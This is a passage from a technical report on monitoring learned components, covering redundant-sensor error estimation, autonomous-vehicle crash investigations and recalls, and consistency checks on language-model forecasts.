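The comparison covers the position, number and strength of the reflections, each with equal weight. The table shows the results for 1,192 real radar frames:

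| | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average heading error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Root-mean-square error | 5.28° | 4.29° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The correction reduced the average error by about 19 percent and made large errors rarer. Engert and colleagues do not report how many frames it made worse, but the number must have been considerable. When they applied the check to the true headings of 7,324 other frames, it moved those headings by 3.35 degrees on average. Half of the network's original errors were below 2.24 degrees, so the correction can easily increase the error when the network is nearly right. It also changed the average signed error from −0.36 to 0.68 degrees. Correcting the heading only when the new one fits much better might avoid some of this damage.

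The published method also cannot detect when every candidate heading is implausible, because it rescales the distances in each frame so that the best candidate for each feature gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A ghost car would therefore have a "best" heading even if no heading fitted the radar points well. To raise an alarm, a monitor would need a limit on the distances before rescaling, and Engert and colleagues do not report recall or false alarms for such a limit.

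All the data come from one car driving in an indoor facility past a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres. Each drive produced roughly 120 frames, so the 1,192 test frames represent only about ten drives. The researchers tuned the model to this sensor and say that another radar would need new settings. They also expect the correction to be less accurate when the radar detects only one side of a car, such as when the car approaches head-on.

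## Estimating missed errors without labelled data

Labelled recordings can show how often a network misses a pedestrian, but the errors that kill people are too rare to measure this way. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate how many labelled frames a direct test would need. They start from German traffic in 2019, with about one death per 250 million kilometres. The table shows their most favourable assumptions:

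| Step | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| One frame per 10 metres over 250 million km | 25 billion |
| Three times the distance, for 95 percent confidence (the 3/n rule) | 75 billion |
| The car must be ten times safer than human drivers | 750 billion |
| Perception may cause at most half of the remaining deaths | 1.5 trillion |

If each frame took five minutes to label at the German minimum wage, the labels would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Testing for injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number of frames about a hundredfold, to 15 billion. Labelling only the frames that look dangerous would save more, but Gottschalk and colleagues reject this because some fatal automated driving accidents began in scenes that looked harmless to people.

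Unlabelled recordings cost far less than labelled ones. If two sensors observe the same road, engineers can use the objects that only one of them found to estimate how many both missed.

### The capture-recapture estimate

Biologists use this method to count the fish in a lake. They mark a first catch, release it, and check what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

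For sensors, let N be the unknown number of real objects. The camera finds n₁ of them, the lidar finds n₂, and m objects are on both lists. If the two sensors miss objects independently, the lidar finds the same share of the camera's objects as of all objects:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

Solving for N gives

N = n₁·n₂ / m

In the following example, the camera finds 900 objects, the lidar 950, and both find 870:

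| | Lidar finds the object | Lidar misses the object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the object | 870 | 30 |
| Camera misses the object | 80 | Unknown |

N is then 900 × 950 / 870, or about 983. At least one sensor found 870 + 30 + 80 = 980 objects, so both sensors missed about 3. The counts in the table also give this figure directly, as 30 × 80 / 870. This estimate has a standard error of about 2 objects from random variation.

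The estimate also depends on correct lists. If the software fails to match ten objects that both sensors found, m falls to 860 and the estimate rises from 2.8 to 4.2. Ghost objects raise it too, because each one is counted as a real object that the other sensor missed.

### When sensors miss the same objects

The larger problem is that the estimate assumes the camera and lidar miss objects independently. A distant pedestrian in dark clothing is hard for a camera to detect and also reflects few laser pulses. Suppose the camera finds only half of the objects that the lidar misses. Then the 30 objects that only the camera found imply another 30 that both missed, about eleven times the original estimate.

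In general, the number of objects that both sensors missed is

θ × 30 × 80 / 870

where θ is an odds ratio. It compares the camera's odds of finding an object that the lidar also found with its odds of finding one that the lidar missed. Independence means θ = 1. The table also gives the correlation between the sensors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the sensors always miss the same objects.

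| θ | Correlation between misses | Objects that both missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 30 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 100 |

All three rows fit the observed counts of 870, 30 and 80 exactly, so the counts can't show which row is right. Recording a thousand times as many objects would reduce the random variation but would not help identify the right row.

Misses can be dependent even if neither sensor affects the other. For example, among 900 nearby and 100 distant objects, the camera might find 98 percent of the nearby ones and 40 percent of the distant ones, while the lidar finds 99 and 50 percent. Even if misses are independent within each group, both sensors miss about 30 objects, nearly all of them distant. The formula gives fewer than 2 such misses when applied to all objects together. For the distant objects alone, it gives the correct total of 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 objects.

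Engineers can therefore improve the estimate by calculating it separately for each distance, object class and type of weather. This only works for causes they have recorded. A log is unlikely to contain the colour of a pedestrian's coat, especially if no sensor detected her.

Dependence can also make the formula overestimate the number of objects that both sensors missed, if each sensor tends to find what the other misses. For example, a lidar provides its own light, so it can detect objects in the dark that a camera misses. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundant sensors by the failure conditions they cover, since more sensors do not guarantee better coverage.

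A third sensor provides some evidence about dependence. If a radar finds 700 real objects, and the camera and lidar both missed 14 of them, this suggests that both miss 2 percent of all objects, or about 20 in the example. But someone has to check that the 14 objects aren't radar ghosts, and the estimate is still too low if the radar tends to miss the same objects.

### Sensor reliability without ground truth

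Berk, Schubert, Kroll, Buschardt and Straub, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, developed a more general method that also accounts for ghosts. They summarise it in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2018), a German conference paper on proving that a vehicle's perception is safe.

The method considers a limited area, such as the lane ahead. At each time step, the area contains either at least one real object or none, and each sensor either reports an object or does not. The model has these unknowns:

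- p, the probability that the area contains a real object
- dᵢ, the probability that sensor i reports an object when there is one
- fᵢ, the probability that sensor i reports an object when there is none
- further parameters for the dependence between sensor errors

The software only observes which sensors report an object. With independent errors, the probability that sensors 1 and 2 report one and sensor 3 does not is

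p·d₁·d₂·(1 − d₃) + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂·(1 − f₃)

The first term covers a real object that sensor 3 missed, and the second covers a ghost that sensors 1 and 2 both reported. With p = 0.3, d = 0.95 and f = 0.02 for every sensor, the terms are 0.0135 and 0.0003, so the model would attribute 98 percent of these cases to a miss by sensor 3. If steam often causes ghosts in both the camera and the lidar, a model that assumes independent errors will count these ghosts as radar misses.

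Each combination of reports has a formula like this. Bayesian estimation then finds the unknown values that best explain how often each combination occurs, and gives an uncertainty range for each value.

A simple count shows how much the data can determine. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ combinations, and because their frequencies add up to 1, they provide 2ⁿ − 1 independent values. With independent errors, the model has 2n + 1 unknowns:

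| Sensors | Observed values | Unknowns with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two sensors are not enough to estimate both misses and ghosts. Capture-recapture works with two only because it assumes that there are no ghosts, which leaves three unknowns. With three sensors, no observed values remain for estimating dependence. Four sensors leave six observed values, but a separate dependence for each pair of sensors, for both misses and ghosts, would add 12 unknowns. The researcher therefore has to choose a simpler model of dependence, such as one with the same correlation for every pair.

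The method gave good results in tests on artificial data, where the truth is known. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, report that it can learn the sensors' reliability and the dependence between their errors, provided the model of dependence is adequate. They say the main challenge is checking this condition without ground truth.

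The method worked less well on real data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested it on an area that five sensors could observe, with high-resolution lidar and human labels as the reference. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the true reliabilities exactly. They may be good enough to find a sensor that performs much worse than the others, but they are too imprecise to show that a sensor meets a strict safety target, because the true miss rate could be 3 percent when the estimate is 1 percent.

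The result also depends on how the software turns object lists into yes-or-no reports. *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (2021), by Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, describes one method. The software tracks the objects from each sensor, uses a clustering algorithm to group nearby tracks from different sensors, and records which sensors contributed to each group.

Kryda, Qiu and colleagues applied such a process to Waymo's dataset in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023). Some settings gave estimates close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the settings. This is a serious weakness because an engineer without labels can't tell which settings give close estimates.

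### How strongly errors are correlated

Even weak correlation greatly affects how much testing a system needs. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*, calculated this for three identical sensors that decide by majority vote. The goal is to show with 95 percent probability that the system makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10 million hours. The table gives the length of test drive needed at the level of an individual sensor, assuming no errors occur:

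| Correlation between sensor errors | Test drive without errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours (about 2,200 years) |

For rare errors, the correlation is roughly the probability that one sensor is wrong when another is wrong, so a correlation of 0.0001 means the sensors share about one error in 10,000.

The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between neural networks are thousands of times higher. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, and recorded when both were wrong:

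| | Handwritten letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Giving the networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. When trained on separate images, each letter network was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on 1 percent of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 raises this to more than 6 percent. When one network is wrong, the other is wrong about 62 percent of the time.

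The researchers then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth of the images. It was close to 1 where the networks were most confident, so comparing the networks would reveal almost none of their confident errors. Wrong labels may explain part of this high correlation, because they make both networks appear wrong at once.

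Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing networks up to five views of the same three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation more than changing the networks did, but not enough to achieve the reduction in test data that independence would allow. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

These toy experiments don't measure the correlation between a real camera, lidar and radar, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. It should be lower, because those sensors work on different physical principles. Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between such sensors, but in the same 2018 paper they list measuring it as an unsolved problem. The experiments do show that using separate networks and separate data is not enough to justify assuming independence.

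Proving that a correlation is low also takes a lot of labelled data. For two independent systems that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is p². With a correlation of ρ, it is approximately

p² + ρ·p

To keep the benefit of redundancy, the error correlation ρ has to be about as small as the failure rate p of each subsystem. A correlation measured on n samples has a random error of about 1/√n, so showing that ρ is below p takes at least roughly 1/p² samples. The failure rate of the combined system is p², and testing that rate directly would take about 3/p² samples. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving independence needs essentially as much data as testing the whole system.

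### What disagreements in a vehicle fleet can show

Customers' cars already carry several sensors, and a manufacturer can log how often their outputs disagree. A fleet that drives 1 million kilometres with two disagreements per 1,000 kilometres records 2,000. If the disagreements are independent, this count varies randomly by about 45, or 2 percent, so a 10 percent rise after a software update would stand out. The manufacturer has to compare drives in similar weather and traffic, or it could mistake the effect of the first snow of winter for a software fault.

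Disagreements can also reveal new types of failure. If the radar in many cars detects an object at the same bridge and the camera does not, an engineer can inspect a few recordings to find out whether the radar is reporting a ghost object or the camera is missing a real one. Once disagreements caused by occlusion or matching mistakes are excluded, the rate of the remaining ones gives a lower limit on errors, since at least one sensor is wrong in each.

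A falling rate doesn't prove that perception has improved. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the camera network from the earlier example using the lidar's detections as labels. The network learns to find more of what the lidar finds, but also to ignore what the lidar misses. The table shows a possible result for the same 983 objects:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lidar finds the object | 80 | 40 |
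| Only the camera finds the object | 30 | 13 |
| Both miss the object | 3 | 20 |
| Disagreements | 110 | 53 |
| Capture-recapture estimate of objects that both missed | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Disagreements fall by about half and the estimate by almost four fifths, while the number of objects that both sensors miss rises almost sevenfold.

Errors that all sensors make together do not show up in these logs. If every sensor misses an overturned lorry, the car records the same thing as on an empty road, and the manufacturer learns of the error only if the driver intervenes or the car crashes.

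## What crash investigations and recalls show

When every check misses an error, a crash may be the first sign of it. Investigators can then compare the software's record with what was on the road. In the United States, companies also file recall reports on safety defects with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is a software update to cars they own.

Crash investigations and recall documents often mix two kinds of error. A perception error is a wrong description of the present, such as classifying a pedestrian as a bicycle. A prediction error is a wrong expectation about what an object will do next, and it can occur even when the object list is correct.

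### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

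| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between both paths | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
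| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software tracked her for the full 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

Misclassifying the pedestrian led the software to mispredict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, but ignored the earlier positions whenever the class changed. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software expected it to stay in place. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to continue along that lane. Neither prediction took her into the car's path.

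The software assigned pedestrians no goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured velocity, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, which conflicted with the assumption that people cross at crosswalks.

A check that each object keeps its class would have flagged an inconsistency 5.2 seconds before impact if the tracker had kept the pedestrian's identifier, but it may not have, because the software treated her as a new object at that moment. A monitor could also have compared each prediction with her later positions. If she walked at 1.4 m/s, the prediction that she would stay in place was wrong by 14 centimetres after a tenth of a second, which could be measurement noise, but by 70 centimetres after half a second. The software ran neither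 check, and the only alert in the timeline came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's car had enough time to stop after its software first changed its classification of the pedestrian, about 5.2 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² per second. Stopping from 72 km/h within these limits takes about 42 metres, and the car was that far from her about 2.2 seconds before impact.

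Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless braking. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop it from 70 km/h in 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have prevented the crash, or at least made the impact much slower. Even without the delay, Uber's limits on braking would have reduced the speed only to about 56 km/h, compared with the 63 km/h at which the car hit her. The software was also designed not to brake fully if it could no longer avoid a collision.

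The car did have an independent check, an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, that used its own radar and camera, but this was switched off during automated driving. Volvo and Uber believed that the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results support the case for independent data, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors and all 20 variations come from one crash.

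The operator was the final safeguard, but she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

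### A towed pickup and a bus with a joint

The crash in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 involved a real vehicle moving in an unusual way, whereas in Tempe the object list was wrong. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was driving in the central turning lane and pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, which were at the back as it was towed, were turned to one side, so the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it.

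Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles as the cause. Neither document reports a perception error, describes the wrong prediction, or gives its duration.

The motion check by Buerkle and colleagues assumes that a vehicle travels in the direction it points, which the towed pickup in this scene does not. Suppose the truck pulls the pickup at 10 m/s, with the pickup's body angled 20 degrees from the line of travel. If the object list correctly records that the pickup faces backwards but gives its speed as a positive number, the check predicts motion in the wrong direction. After a tenth of a second, the predicted and measured positions are almost 2 metres apart. If the list treats the pickup as reversing, the gap is 35 centimetres, which still exceeds the smallest possible margin of 28 centimetres. The check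 can therefore raise an alarm at nearly every time step even though the position, speed and heading are all correct.

A monitor that responded by changing the heading would introduce an error into a correct output. It would be safer to keep the heading and predict the pickup's next position from its observed motion. The alarm would still be useful, because a mismatch that stays the same for several seconds suggests that the motion model doesn't fit the object.

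A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, so the second encounter was not an independent trial. Nobody was injured, and Waymo began updating its 444 affected vehicles nine days after the crashes.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus (two sections connected by a joint). Cruise's April *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still treated the hidden front as moving forward and predicted that the rear would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

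The track of the bus's hidden front section was coasting, but the rear section was in plain view, so a monitor could have compared the rear's predicted and measured positions. If a bus travelling at 8 m/s braked at 2 m/s², its rear would be 4 metres behind its predicted position after two seconds. A rule on length would also work, because a front section that continued at 8 m/s would make the bus appear 4 metres longer.

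But a check based on the same motion model as the prediction could make matters worse, because it would classify the predicted front as plausible and the measured braking of the rear as implausible. Cruise does not report whether its software included such a check. It had introduced the fault in a January 2023 update and installed a fix on all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

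On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical review of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car's software had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds, but its tracking became intermittent after the Nissan struck her. Just before the second impact, the Cruise car's body hid most of her from its lidar sensors. They could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

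The collision software used this track to locate the impact, and wrongly placed it on the car's side. The car was supposed to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in the stored map made the software look for another place to stop.

The next table shows what happened after the impact, using Exponent's times:

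| Seconds after impact | Available evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collision detected, wrong position for the pedestrian | Side collision assumed |
| 0.23 | Front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes | Braking continues |
| 1.78 | Her legs are visible in a side camera | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Her legs are still visible | Car moves off |
| 3.8 | Traction control detects wheel slip | Car continues |
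| 5.8 | One wheel has turned differently from the others | Car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | | Car stands still |

The position error thus persisted for almost nine seconds. The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

A consistency check that compared the rotation of the four wheels to detect malfunctions finally stopped the car. Her body's resistance had caused a mismatch, though the check did not identify the cause. It triggered four seconds after the movement began, and the car took another three seconds to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

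Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the software should not have "forgotten" a pedestrian who had just been hit nearby. A rule that a tracked person cannot simply vanish would have addressed this, depending on which disappearances it allowed. The rule from Hekmatnejad and colleagues allows a disappearance if another object could be hiding the person, and here the car itself was hiding her. A monitor could reasonably allow this disappearance, but it should then keep the car from moving until someone has located her.

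Human staff could have provided another check. Remote assistants connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact and realised that it had hit a pedestrian, but by then the car was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval to move again.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have been early enough. The car sent one at 0.25 seconds. Exponent still concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, which left about two seconds to start braking. Koopman's view that the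 car could have stopped in time fits the figures better.

Failing to anticipate the woman's fall into the lane was a prediction error. The software had checked whether she or the Nissan might cross its own vehicle's path, but not whether the two might collide. The wrong position estimate after impact was a perception error, which better traffic prediction would not have corrected by then.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023), which covered 950 vehicles, that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. An error this rare is very unlikely to appear in a labelled dataset.

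### Recalls from 2025 and 2026

It can be difficult to tell from recent filings which part of the software failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none with injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so the software could have missed a chain, or detected it and driven on.

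A chain is difficult to check for with lidar. The main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, which may differ from the lidar in the recalled cars, has beams about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A taut, level chain 3 centimetres thick can lie between two beams until the car is about 5 metres away. If a camera network detects the chain, a comparison with lidar may flag the correct detection as a ghost.

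An earlier recall of 672 vehicles also involved the map. NHTSA (2024) describes the defect as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists older software and an older map as affected.

By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an error in prediction and decision-making. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing lights and then drove on too early. The software was designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was in the way. The filing reports no collisions and no fault in detecting the buses. A perception monitor would have had nothing to flag, because the object list could be correct. A rule on the car's own behaviour, such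 as "do not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out", could have caught the mistake.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing motorway ramps and drove into planned construction zones, five times on a single day. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

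Because the Phoenix closures were planned, a list of roadworks could have served as an independent check. If the list shows a ramp as closed and the network classifies it as open, the car can stay off the ramp until someone resolves the conflict. Waymo's remedy includes better identification of planned construction zones, improved recognition by the software, and lower speeds when the car may be in such a zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain output, and the monitor can trigger it without determining which source is right.

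The table separates the errors in the main cases:

| Case | Perception error | Prediction or decision error |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Wrong and changing class | Wrong path, delayed braking |
| Towed pickup | None reported | Wrong path |
| Articulated bus | Wrong motion of the hidden front | Late braking for the visible rear |
| San Francisco pedestrian | Wrong position at impact | No anticipation of her fall into the lane |
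| Chains and gates | Possible | Possible |
| School buses | None reported | Wrong belief that the car was in the way |
| Construction zones | Missed signs, possibly missed zones | Possibly wrong priorities |

### Why these cases cannot measure coverage

Investigators study failures, so their reports don't show how many similar errors the checks caught. Suppose one company's monitor catches 990 of 1,000 dangerous errors, while another's catches none of ten. If every missed error causes a crash, both companies have ten crashes, even though the first monitor caught 99 percent of the errors. Companies have little reason to publish the errors their monitors catch. They also notice more incidents than the public does. For example, Waymo found the first known school-bus event through its own monitoring, and the event had led to no citation.

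An alarm on every change of class could have raised many false alarms, even though it seems an easy solution in hindsight after the Tempe crash. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. If a harmless object had changed class just once per trip, the rule would have raised about 50,000 false alarms on this route before the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash.

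Replaying a crash is a very narrow test of a fix. Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and Uber also simulated the conditions of its own crash. Neither result shows how the software would handle other unusual scenes.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. Waymo left the cause field blank in its report on the pickup. Cruise commissioned Exponent's review, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The NTSB report is more independent and far more detailed, but it also relies on data that Uber supplied.

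## Checks for learned components whose outputs obey no physical law

The software in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes described people and vehicles, and physics limits how those can move. No physical law limits a medical diagnosis, an election forecast or a written explanation of why a car is changing lanes. A monitor has to check such outputs against logic and probability, the rules of a profession, a second calculation of the same answer, or a learned model of normal cases.

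### Rules of logic and probability

Suppose a model gives a 70 percent probability that a bill will pass and, in a separate query, a 50 percent probability that it will not. The two should add up to 100 percent, so at least one is wrong. A monitor can detect the error before the vote, but it can't identify which answer is wrong. If the model answers 90 and 10 percent, the check passes even if the bill has almost no chance.

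The check tests only the sum, so it misses an error that raises one probability by 70 points and lowers the other by 70, just as the residual test misses an equal error in three distance sensors.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for models whose answers nobody can verify. If several questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must satisfy a corresponding relationship, so a model whose answers violate that relationship has made at least one mistake.

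They first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If no pawns are left and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, then at 0 percent after the move it had recommended. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

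Fluri and colleagues tested language models on forecasting questions. The table shows the share of strong violations, which score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 53% | 11% | 3% |
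| Rewording does not change the answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Quantities such as world records move in only one direction | 42% | 16% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B)·P(B) = P(B given A)·P(A) | 69% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayes results look worse partly because of how they are scored. The score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of 0.04 already counts as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the two probabilities must add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100 percent to count as one.

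The new prompt reduced negation failures from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs. Failures on the other two checks rose by five cases each, which may be due to chance. A model can evidently satisfy one rule more often without becoming more consistent in general.

### Does consistency indicate accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations of ten rules in a common unit, the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory probabilities. If the model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the profit is

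profit = −2·ln( √(p·(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)·q) )

This is about 0.01 for 50 and 60 percent, and the researchers chose that value as the threshold for a failure. It is about 0.04 for the bill with 70 and 50 percent, and 0 for 90 and 10 percent.

They tested eight language models on questions from prediction markets and news articles, and compared the violations with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The table shows five of the ten rules, with failure rates for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the market questions.

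| Rule | Failures of o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A)·P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

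Rules about conditional probability were the best guide to accuracy. The simplest rule was unreliable, since forecasters that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions. Part of any correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models do better at most things. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so consistency added some information.

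Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about a stock's return the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. One model gave two neighbouring ranges 40 and 38.33 percent, which add up to 78.33 percent, but gave the two together 81.67 percent. Software then calculated the smallest adjustment that would make all 14 answers consistent.

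The models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. The average adjustment was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings on the two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

These correlations are measured across whole models, so they help a company choose between forecasters. A monitor, however, has to judge individual answers, and a model with a good record can still give answers about one bill that are consistent with each other but wrong.

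When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, the inconsistency in its answers almost disappeared, presumably because the model could make them agree. A monitor meant to expose contradictions should therefore send each question in a separate session.

### Professional rules and their exceptions

Some rules come from the field in which a model works, such as the rule that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with better and worse versions of each record, and asked whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The check exposes mistakes even when people disagree about the right decision, but it would not catch a model that refused everyone bail.

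Medical rules often have less clear limits. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and European Society of Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of it for a diagnosis. Researchers told Kang and colleagues that networks that classify heart recordings can switch rapidly between diagnoses. Kang and colleagues turned the guideline into a rule that flags such switches within 30 seconds, and all 50 inspected alarms were correct.

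But episodes of irregular atrial activity can be shorter than the 30-second limit. *Brief episodes of rapid irregular atrial activity (micro-AF) are a risk marker* notes that the limit is based on consensus and investigates whether shorter episodes indicate undetected fibrillation. *Short-duration atrial fibrillation in ischemic stroke* describes such episodes as a possible "diagnostic blind spot".

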